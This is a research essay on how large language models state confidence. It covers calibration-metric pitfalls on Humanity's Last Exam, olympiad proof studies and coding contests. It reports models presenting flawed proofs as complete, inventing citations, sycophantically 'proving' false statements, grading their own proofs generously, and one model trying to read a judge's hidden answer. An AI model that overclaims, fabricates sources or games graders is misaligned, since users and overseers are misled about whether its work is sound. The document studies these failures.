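Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 right. It states 95% confidence in 500 answers and 5% in the other 500, so its average confidence is 50%. The table compares two ways the 30 right answers could be split between these groups, and also includes a model that states 3% confidence in every answer.

| | Right answers split evenly | All right answers at 95% | Always 3% |
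|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 95% confidence | 15 of 500 | 30 of 500 | – |
| Right at 5% confidence | 15 of 500 | 0 of 500 | – |
| Overconfidence | 47 points | 47 points | 0 |
| ECE | 47 points | 47 points | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 65% | 63% | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.029 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model gives half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 5%, and 3% of the answers in each half are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 92 and 2 points, and the RMS error is √(½ × 0.92² + ½ × 0.02²), or about 65%. The stated confidence is useless, since an answer at 95% is no more likely to be right than one at 5%.

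If all the right answers are in the confident half, a user can discard the other 500 answers without losing any right ones. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 89 and 5 points, but the ECE is unchanged and the RMS error has dropped by only two points. The AUROC does reflect the difference. Each right answer has higher confidence than 500 wrong ones and ties with the other 470. With ties counting as half, the AUROC is (500 + 235)/970, or 0.76.

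The model that always states 3% has the best calibration in the table, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can do this at any accuracy by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. The calibration error is exactly zero when all answers with the same confidence go into one group. HLE's groups of 100 would split them up, and the error would be a point or two because the 30 right answers would not spread perfectly evenly across the groups.

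Methods that adjust a model's confidence afterwards can benefit from the same effect. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), some methods ended up with temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on every question. This reduced the ECE by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the best ECE in some of its tables because methods that flatten the scores can reach a "degenerate near-zero ECE".

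### Why a low Brier score is also easy to get

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but discrimination has little effect on it when accuracy is near zero. A model that states its accuracy *a* as its confidence every time has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.029 at 3% accuracy. One that states 0% every time does almost as well, with a score of 0.030, equal to its accuracy. In the example, moving all the right answers into the confident half improved the score by 0.027, while replacing the confidence with a constant improved it by about 0.4.

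Even at much higher accuracy, models can score worse than a constant confidence level would. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing on four-option questions at 25% confidence.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models HLE questions and told them that wrong answers would cost points. Alongside the Brier score, they calculated the average accuracy of the remaining answers as one discards the least confident ones first (the AUARC, or area under the accuracy-rejection curve). Higher is better, though a more accurate model also scores higher on it without ranking its answers any better. Three of the models had almost the same AUARC:

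| Model | Average confidence | Brier score | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 0.332 | 0.178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 0.701 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 93.5% | 0.783 | 0.175 |

GPT-5-nano had the best Brier score of all ten models, mainly because it stated the lowest confidence. Gemini 3 Flash had by far the highest AUARC, 0.533, but its average confidence was 89% and its Brier score was worse, at 0.485. Any model with an accuracy below 33% could beat GPT-5-nano's Brier score by stating 0% confidence for every answer.

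Lower confidence is still useful to a user. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares two hypothetical models that are both right 65% of the time, one always stating 65% confidence and the other 99%. They have the same AUROC, but only the model stating 99% would lead someone to act on its answers without checking. AUROC, which measures discrimination, is therefore not enough on its own either.

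Wang and colleagues' experiment penalized wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 10/11, or 91%. The models still answered almost everything. When Wang and colleagues withheld the answers whose stated confidence was too low, GPT-5-nano's score (scaled for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.688 to −0.004, the best result of the ten models. A model that never answers scores zero, so GPT-5-nano was probably left with almost no answers. All ten models still scored below zero, so even the answers they were surest of were not reliable enough to be worth giving.

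### How few right answers make the AUROC uncertain

The AUROC distinguishes useful from useless confidence in the example, but at low accuracy it depends on very few right answers. Moving one of the 30 right answers from the 5% half to the 95% half raises it by about 0.017. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, between 10 and 20 of the 30 would still fall in the 95% half about 19 times out of 20, giving an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.59. A measured value of 0.58 would therefore be weak evidence that the model's confidence was related to correctness.

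Adding more questions that the model gets wrong barely narrows the range. With 30 right answers and 100,000 wrong ones, it is still about 0.41 to 0.59. Halving its width takes about four times as many right answers. GPT-4o got 2.7% of HLE's 2,500 questions right, or about 68, which would give a range of roughly 0.44 to 0.56 if its confidence followed the same half-and-half pattern.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared methods by AUROC on two sets of answers. On the set of 10,541 answers, the estimates were precise enough to separate some of the methods. On the set of 164, the intervals were about eight times as wide and overlapped too much to rank the methods.

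Very high accuracy causes the same problem because wrong answers are scarce. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports an AUROC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers, and on one exam GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes to qualify. That minimum is low, since with the half-and-half pattern, moving one right answer out of five changes the AUROC by about 0.1.

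### How filtering can make a calibrated model look overconfident

Models' accuracy on HLE was low partly because contributors had to submit questions that the leading models had failed. Choosing questions this way distorts calibration as well as accuracy.

A model that states 60% confidence in its answer to each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 600 right is perfectly calibrated on that set. If the test's organisers keep only the 400 questions it missed, its average confidence is still 60% but its accuracy is zero. The model then appears overconfident by 60 points, even though it was calibrated on the full set.

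The distortion is smaller if the model's confidence varies with its chance of success. Suppose it states 95% for half the candidates and 25% for the rest, and is calibrated at both levels. It misses 25 questions in the confident half and 375 in the other. Its average confidence on those 400 is 29%, so it looks overconfident by 29 points instead of 60. A model that stated 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones would not look overconfident. A test made up of a model's own mistakes therefore measures how confident the model is when it is wrong. This is useful to know, but a good score requires discrimination as well as calibration.

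On HLE, this problem affects the six models that the organisers used as a filter: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The effect could be large, because only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts produced questions that passed the filter. If o1 had stated 93% confidence on all 70,000 and got every rejected question right, its accuracy would have been about 81% and its overconfidence about 12 points, compared with 85 on the finished exam. This is an unrealistic extreme, since a right answer from any one model was enough to reject a question that called for a written answer. Still, the 85-point gap is weak evidence of how overconfident o1 was on expert questions in general.

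Asking the model the same questions again reduces the effect, by an amount that depends on how much its answers vary. If the model in the 60% example had succeeded or failed purely by luck, it would get 60% of the 400 questions right on a second attempt and would no longer look overconfident. If it always repeated its mistakes, the effect would stay the same. Suppose it solves half of the candidate questions nine times in ten and the other half three times in ten. The filter then keeps about 50 of the easier questions and 350 of the harder ones. On a second attempt, the model gets 150 of the 400 right, so its accuracy is 37.5% and it looks overconfident by 22.5 points.

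The published HLE scores come from a fresh run, but the four launch models that had been used to choose the questions still got only 2.7% to 8.0% right, so most of their mistakes evidently weren't bad luck. Phan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of zero where the setting was available, which makes a model favour its most likely token and reduces the variation between runs.

Models that weren't used to filter the questions give better evidence of overconfidence. The filter probably lowered their accuracy too, because models tend to share some mistakes, but it did not directly select questions they got wrong. DeepSeek R1, one of these models, still had a calibration error of 73%. Another, o3-mini, stated 96% confidence on average but got 13.4% of the text questions right. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the exam that replaces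 some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. If "easy" means that current models could answer them, the new version will exaggerate those models' overconfidence too.

### Comparing o3 with random numbers

In April 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI examined why o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors on HLE than earlier models. They kept each model's answers but replaced the stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, then recalculated the error.

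| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Three of the models did much worse than random numbers. o3 did slightly better, but Han and colleagues found the difference was not statistically significant. They also found that o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole scale, as a random number generator would, while o1 stated high confidence for most answers.

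Han and colleagues then divided the confidence scale into ten equal ranges and plotted the accuracy in each. The curve was fairly flat, so o3's high-confidence answers were not clearly more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. They published no AUROC, but a flat curve implies a value not far from 0.5. They concluded that o3's calibration error was lower because its confidence was more evenly spread, and noted that on a test where most models score low, a model can improve its result just by stating lower confidence.

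o3 was less overconfident than o1 all the same. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 35 points instead of 85, and its accuracy accounted for only 12 points of that improvement. Someone who reads "55%" has more reason to check an answer than someone who reads "93%". The HLE results just give no sign that o3 knew which answers most needed checking.

### Errors smaller than the formula allows

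The random baseline has a simple formula. Let *u* be a random confidence between 0 and 1 and *a* the model's accuracy. Since *u* has nothing to do with correctness, every group has an accuracy of about *a*, and the average squared gap is

average of (u − a)² = variance of u + (average of u − a)² = 1/12 + (½ − a)²

so the expected error is

random baseline = √( 1/12 + (½ − a)² )

For o1, with *a* = 0.08, this gives √(0.083 + 0.176), or 51%. Scale's figure is 45%, and the other three are also too low. Chance differences between groups cannot explain the shortfall, because on average they raise the calibration error.

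The models' own calibration errors are also too low. All four are below the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is the minimum possible RMS error over all the answers.

| Model | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported error | Random baseline from the formula | Reported random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.0 | 83 | 51 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 80 | 47 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 57 | 43 | 39 |
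| o3 | 34.7 | 34 | 41 | 36 |

Rounding could account for o3's 34 against 34.7, but not for the other three.

A likely explanation is that the code used to calculate the error leaves the last group of answers out of the sum but still divides by the total number of answers. Phan and colleagues use existing code by Hendrycks and colleagues with its default settings, which sorts answers by confidence into groups of about 100. The last group would contain the most confident answers. If it also included those left over after the answers were divided into hundreds, it would make up 4% to 8% of the exam.

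This explanation fits the numbers well. Leaving out the top 4% to 7% of random confidences gives baselines of 45–48% for o1, 41–43% for o3-mini, 38–40% for o4-mini and 36–38% for o3, and all four of Scale's figures lie in these ranges. The same omission would lower the error for o1's own confidence from 85% to 82% or 83%. The bug is inferred from these figures and remains unproven, since some other fault could produce a similar pattern.

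If it is right, published HLE calibration errors are a few points too low, and the missing answers are the ones the models were most confident in. The comparison between o3 and random numbers would still hold if Scale used the same program for both.

### A check on easy problems

o3 might have stated lower confidence on HLE because it recognised that the questions were hard, or because it was less confident about everything. To find out, Han and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8k, the public set of grade-school maths problems, using the same prompt.

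| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |

On these problems o3 was underconfident by about 13 points, so its lower confidence on HLE was partly due to a general tendency to report low confidence. o4-mini did better on this comparison, with 99% confidence on the easy problems and 77% on the hard ones.

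The experimenters found no obvious pattern in when o3 gave low confidence, so they added a phrase to the prompt asking for an explanation of the score. o3 didn't give one, but it stopped giving scores between 0% and 50%. Its average confidence rose to 90%, and its calibration error on these problems fell from 24% to 9%. Its accuracy hardly changed (96.9%), and the other models' calibration errors stayed the same. Because one phrase had such a large effect, it is hard to treat o3's original calibration error as a fixed property of the model.

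All four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8k, which Han and colleagues took as a sign that the models were not completely uncalibrated. But the drop in confidence was far too small to match the drop in accuracy. Between GSM8k and HLE, o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29, while o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its confidence by 7.

The GSM8k table shows the same effect as the constant 3%, but on easy problems. o1 and o3-mini gave 100% confidence for nearly every answer, and their calibration errors were only 4% because nearly every answer was right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes the same effect in small models that answer questions about images. Their stated confidence was nearly constant, and their ECE was between about 2 and 12 points in most conditions but 65 points in one low-light setting.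 On clear images, charts of confidence against accuracy looked the same for stated confidence and for a measure taken from inside the model, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal measure.

### Why calibration error does not measure hallucination

HLE's organisers had at first called high calibration error a sign of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly about how training and tests reward guessing, give two counterexamples:

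- A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence hallucinates every time, but has a calibration error of zero.
- A model that is always right and always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, but has a calibration error of 100%.

The always-wrong model is an extreme version of the model that states 3% confidence in every answer. Kalai and colleagues add that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers than to label them as doubtful, because some users ignore the warning.

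The example of a model that is always wrong matters more than the example of one that is always right, because it shows that calibration error can fall without falsehoods becoming less common. From o1 to o3, calibration error fell by 49 points, from 83% to 34%, while the share of wrong answers fell by 12 points, from 92% to 80%. The always-right example has no bearing on the HLE launch results, because those models were nearly always wrong and did produce confident falsehoods.

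### What to report when accuracy is low

Average confidence and accuracy should come first, side by side. "93% confident, 8% right" is more informative than "calibration error 83%", and readers can understand it without knowing how the program grouped the answers. A count of confident mistakes is also useful. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text, and reports that 0.3% of all answers from Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.1% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. The DeepSeek model stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Taken together, the averages and the count show that most of its overconfidence came from wrong answers below the 80% mark.

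A calibration error or Brier score needs baselines for comparison. The easier one to beat is confidence chosen at random. A much harder one gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy. This constant has an unfair advantage if researchers set it after seeing the results, but they can avoid this by choosing it on half of the questions and testing it on the other half.

Discrimination needs its own measure because equally calibrated confidence scores can differ widely in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers. Their ECEs were 3.6 and 4.3 points, not a statistically significant difference, but agreement was more than twice as good on the part of the Brier score that reflects the separation of easy cases from hard ones. The comparison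 is rough because the two sets of questions were not identical.

Any AUROC should be reported with the number of right answers and a confidence interval. A common way to get the interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of the same size from the model's answers, allowing repeats, recalculates the AUROC for each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On a test with 30 right answers, the interval will often include 0.5, in which case the test is too small to show whether the AUROC differs from chance.

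An easier set of questions, like GSM8k in o3's case, helps distinguish a model that recognises difficulty from one that states low confidence on everything. But GSM8k and HLE are at opposite extremes of difficulty, and Han and colleagues suggest adding intermediate tests, where a model gets many answers right and many wrong.

Researchers should report results for the easy and hard sets separately. Suppose a hypothetical model gives 100% confidence on each of 1,000 easy questions and gets 964 right, then gives 93% on each of 1,000 hard ones and gets 80 right. Its confidence never varies within a set, so the AUROC for each set is 0.5. Pooling the two sets raises the AUROC to 0.94, although the model has only distinguished the easy set from the hard one.

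## Flawed olympiad proofs presented as complete, 2025

Humanity's Last Exam left out proofs because no program could grade them. Mathematical olympiads are well suited to testing proofs because they publish new problems every year and experienced people can mark the solutions. In 2025, researchers gave reasoning models olympiad problems soon after publication. The models failed most of them and almost always presented the failed proofs as complete. Models have since become very good at olympiad problems, so the low scores apply only to the models of 2025.

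### The USA olympiad of March 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six problems for the country's best high-school mathematicians. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the 2025 problems within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times. The researchers prompted the models for a thorough proof with no important steps missing, and warned that stating the result was not enough. They did not ask a model how confident it was or whether it had succeeded.

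The four graders had competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven, for a maximum total of 42. The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own.

The six models in the first round all scored below 5%, from 0.9 points for o3-mini to 2.0 for DeepSeek R1. The team later added five more models. Of these, Grok 3 scored 2.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, or about 25%. o4-mini scored 8.0, o3 9.1 and a new version of R1 12.6, but these three came out after the problems were public, so their training data might have included solutions. The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

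The other seven models produced 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. Petrov and colleagues report that the models "almost always claimed to have solved the problems". The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at problem 2, where it said it could not give a rigorous solution. If a claim to have solved a problem counts as 100% confidence, the seven weakest models were overconfident by nearly 100 percentage points. This measure is harsh, because a model that writes "this completes the proof" might still have stated 60% if asked for a number.

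Human contestants also fail most often because they cannot find a solution, but according to Petrov and colleagues they usually know when they haven't found one. The researchers did not measure this, though their graders had plenty of experience as contestants. A flawed proof presented as complete is harder to check than one that stops halfway, because the reader has to search it line by line for the error instead of seeing where the contestant got stuck.

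### A flawed proof, step by step

Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients and distinct, nonzero roots. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking argued as follows:

1. Suppose that all the roots of P are real.
2. Let the roots be 1, 2, …, n.
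3. Then (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides P.
4. Since 1, 2, …, k are all positive, none of this divisor's coefficients is zero. With k = 2, for example, it is x² − 3x + 2.
5. This contradicts the condition that every such divisor has a zero coefficient. Therefore P has a nonreal root.

The algebra is correct, but the proof fails at step 2, where the model picked one convenient set of real roots. The argument has to work for every set. If the first two roots were −1 and 1, the divisor in step 3 would be x² − 1, which has no x term, and step 4 would fail. Another pair of roots might still give a suitable divisor, but proving that one always exists is the hard part of the problem, and the model skipped it without comment.

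### What else went wrong

The graders recorded the first serious error in each solution and sorted these errors into four types. The most common was flawed logic, which included taking unjustified steps and labeling crucial steps as trivial, as o3-mini often did. Some solutions relied on a false or unproven assumption, for example that a certain point in the geometry problem lay outside a circle.

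In other solutions, the whole approach was wrong. In Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. Models often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts, so agreement between attempts would have been a misleading sign of confidence.

Errors of calculation were less common, but one by the original DeepSeek R1 would have been easy to catch. Problem 5 asks for which values of k a certain expression is always an integer, and the answer is every even k. R1 ruled out k = 4 because it calculated

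1⁴ + 7⁴ + 21⁴ + 35⁴ + 35⁴ + 21⁴ + 7⁴ + 1⁴ = 1,894,391

which is not divisible by 8. The correct total is 3,395,016, which is. The terms come in equal pairs, so the total must be even, and R1's was odd.

Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to invent sources when it could not find a proof. All four of its solutions to problem 6 cited works that the graders could not trace, including a paper with an emoji in its title. A reader who trusted the citations would have thought the missing steps had been proved.

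### Rewards for the final answer

Petrov and colleagues link some of these habits to how developers train reasoning models. A program typically extracts the final answer, which the model has learned to put in a box, and rewards the model if the answer is correct. A model would get the full reward for proving that the answer to problem 5 is every even k, but also for testing a few small cases, noticing the pattern and writing down the same answer. It would get no reward if it reported the pattern but said it had no proof and therefore gave no final answer.

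Under this scheme, guessing from a pattern is a good strategy, and checking the argument helps only if it changes the answer. Olympiad graders apply nearly the opposite standard. The research group Epoch AI explains that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point out of seven at the IMO.

One solution to problem 5 clearly shows the effect of this training. The model QwQ worked out that the answer was all even numbers, but boxed only the number 2 on the grounds that the problem required a boxed answer, although the problem did not mention boxes.

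The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training the same model with and without rewards for sound proofs. It is also incomplete, because a model could learn to write careless proofs from other parts of its training.

### Models as graders of their own proofs

Petrov and colleagues tested whether models that write bad proofs can still recognise them. They gave three of the models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer, and had them grade all the solutions. The table shows the average marks out of 42.

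| Proofs written by | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| All eleven models | 4.6 | 9.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human graders did, Claude 3.7 about 12 times and o4-mini twice. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were almost as generous to the other models, so their problem was poor checking more than favouritism. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured models from its own developer. It gave proofs by OpenAI's models about 8.5 points more than the human graders did, and proofs by other companies' models about 2.8 points more.

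Lemmata's blog post *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* describes a small experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. The blogger gave it the 12 problems from the 2024 IMO and the 2025 USAMO and told it to end with "A complete proof was not found" if it could not prove the statement rigorously. The blogger judged nine of the solutions inadequate, and Gemini had reported failure on three of those nine.

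The blogger then showed Gemini each of the other nine solutions in a new chat and asked whether the proof was largely complete or had significant gaps. Gemini accepted the three good proofs and rejected four of the six bad ones. It identified the gap in one of the other two but classified it as not critical. Over the two rounds, Gemini caught seven of nine bad proofs and rejected no good ones. With the same prompts, o3-mini caught six of its eleven bad proofs.

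In a test on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, Gemini rejected four of its 12 solutions and accepted eight. The blogger agreed with all four rejections and thought seven of the accepted solutions were correct, but said the true number might be five. These counts are rough because there were few problems and only one marker, and the 2024 problems may have been in Gemini's training data. The results suggest that the wording of the USAMO prompt explains part of the overclaiming, since Gemini sometimes reported failure when it had a set phrase for doing so. But it still presented six of nine flawed proofs as complete in the first round.

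### The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025

Four months later, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six IMO problems to six models as part of *MathArena*, a project that tests models on newly published contests. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winning proof. The scores are averages over four runs.

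| Model | Points out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 32% |
| o3 | 7.0 | 17% |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 2.9 | 7% |

A bronze medal at the 2025 IMO required 19 points. On four contests that asked only for final answers, GPT-5 averaged 91% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80%. The IMO problems are harder, so the need for a proof explains only part of the difference between these averages and the models' IMO scores.

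One of the graders looked through some of the 32 original proofs and informally estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. If that is about right, the models could often pick the better of two proofs. This is compatible with the inflated marks in the USAMO experiment, because a model can give every proof too many points and still rank them correctly. In the terms used for stated confidence, such a model has good discrimination but poor calibration.

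That same month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their experimental systems had each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, just enough for a gold medal. Three former IMO medallists hired by OpenAI graded its proofs and agreed on every score. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, according to a statement by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Epoch AI pointed out that the five problems were of easy to medium difficulty by IMO standards and that problem 6 was far harder.

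### What OpenAI's system did on problem 6

Neither system solved problem 6, but OpenAI's abstained instead of submitting a flawed proof. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the three researchers behind the system, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sheryl Hsu said that the team had spent a lot of computing power on the problem and that the model ended by saying "No answer" instead of making up a solution. She was responding to the host's suggestion that the model "didn't even attempt" it.

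The researchers could also see signs of doubt as the model worked. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that its reasoning often contained the word "good" when it was confident and many question marks when it was unsure. Hsu recalled seeing remarks such as "Seems hard". Brown also said that a Stanford mathematician had sent OpenAI the same problem after each new reasoning model came out. The new system still could not solve it, but was the first to recognise this.

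This was a real change from the behaviour of the USAMO models, but the public evidence for it is limited to two unsolved problems that the developers chose to mention. They gave no figures for how often the system abstained or how often it still presented a wrong proof. Brown said only that it acknowledged not knowing "at least more frequently" than before.

The improvement had not reached ordinary users either. Alexander Wei, the project's leader, told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that ChatGPT still did not reliably know when it didn't know something. In the same interview, Hsu said that the new methods were not in GPT-5. She added that problems with a single numerical answer are easy to check and that reasoning models already handled them well, whereas proofs may be mostly right but contain errors. The team had designed its training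 for tasks like proofs, which fits the view that rewarding only final answers had been part of the problem.

### Proofs of false statements

Grading proofs is slow, and graders can miss subtle mistakes. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) reduced this difficulty by asking models to prove false statements, so any apparent proof had to contain an error.

They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 contests. GPT-5-mini used the correct solutions to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement. An IMO medallist on the team then improved the wording and discarded unsuitable cases, leaving 504 problems. One is the polynomial problem from the USAMO, changed to require a proof that P has no nonreal root. GPT-5-mini also classified the responses by majority vote over three runs, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 250.

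The table shows how often each model solved the original problem, and how often it "proved" the false version without noticing the flaw.

| Model | Solved the original | "Proved" the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | 46.8% | 43.4% |
| o4-mini | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 55.6% |
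| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |

Models that solved more of the original problems tended to claim proofs of fewer false statements, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was a clear exception. Among the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 claimed to prove 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original, and 47.7% when it could not. It was therefore more likely to produce a bogus proof on harder problems, where a user would have more trouble spotting it.

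Petrov and colleagues describe these errors as sycophancy, meaning uncritical acceptance of what the user says. Someone who writes "prove that" implies that the statement is true, and a model may go along without being confident that it is. When they told the models to check the statement first, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of these errors fell by 34 points, so trust in the user seems to explain many of them. Most of the improvement across models came from responses that solved the correct version of the problem without saying that the user's version was false.

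However, deference to the user cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, when the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, the rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 points.

Stated confidence was little help in finding the bad proofs. The researchers drew 16 responses per problem from each of two Qwen models, asked for a confidence with each, and kept either the most or the least confident response. The largest reduction in the rate of false proofs was 6.4 points, from keeping Qwen3-235B's least confident response. Having a model choose the best of four responses worked slightly better, lowering the rate by 5.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 8.6 for the larger. But the models often chose a false proof even when one of the four responses had avoided the error.

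### Olympiad results in 2026

Scores were much higher a year after the first USAMO test. In MathArena's evaluation on the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026). In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get a perfect score at the IMO, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Cheap models had improved too. Cline, which makes a coding tool, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points in its test on that year's IMO problems, one more than a gold medal required.

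A model that solves every problem has no failed proofs to present as complete, so these scores cannot show whether models have become better at recognising failure. The marking of the 2026 USAMO gives some evidence that models still overrated their own work. MathArena used three models as graders, with human review, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave inflated marks to their own proofs, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* (2026). MathArena has also made its tests of false statements harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a set of plausible but false claims derived from recent research papers.

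## New programming problems and coding agents, 2025 to 2026

A computer can grade a program by running it on inputs with known outputs, whereas somebody has to read a proof to grade it. A model can run the same kind of test before it submits a program, a check it lacks on exam questions. There is little evidence about models' confidence on new programming problems, because the contests with the newest problems recorded only whether the programs worked, and the studies that asked models for probabilities mostly used older tasks that may have been in the training data.

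### Contest problems collected live, June 2025

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems collected up to 25 April 2025. They came from the contest site Codeforces and from competitions such as the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students. The team captured problems as they appeared in live contests, before anyone had published a solution. Olympiad medallists then labelled each problem with the techniques it required.

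Codeforces rates people and problems on the same scale. The chance that someone with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d is

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

so a contestant has a 50% chance on a problem that matches their own rating. Zheng and colleagues called problems easy up to 2000, medium up to 3000 and hard above that. Hard problems defeat more than 99.9% of contestants. The models had to write each program in C++ without running it, and the table shows how often their first attempt was right.

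| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high effort) | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The other models also scored zero on the hard problems, as expected from their ratings. Under the formula, even o4-mini has only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The sample was also small. The easy and medium percentages are consistent with 71 problems in each tier, and if the hard tier was the same size, a model able to solve 4% of such problems would still score zero about one time in 18.

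To find out why programs failed, the medallists compared 125 rejected submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the example inputs in the problem statement, which a single test run would have exposed.

Zheng and colleagues write that models often produce "confidently incorrect justifications". This is the annotators' impression, not a calibration result, because the prompt asked for a program and not a probability. Two responses they reproduce from o3-mini at high effort suggest the opposite. The problem was to write a program that works out a hidden expression by querying the judge's software. One response tried to read the hidden answer directly, in case the judge supplied it. The other handled only the simplest case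 and warned that it was "almost certainly wrong" on many others. A contest judge would reject such a program with or without the warning, so pass rates cannot distinguish overconfident failures from those the model acknowledged.

### Contest results since 2025

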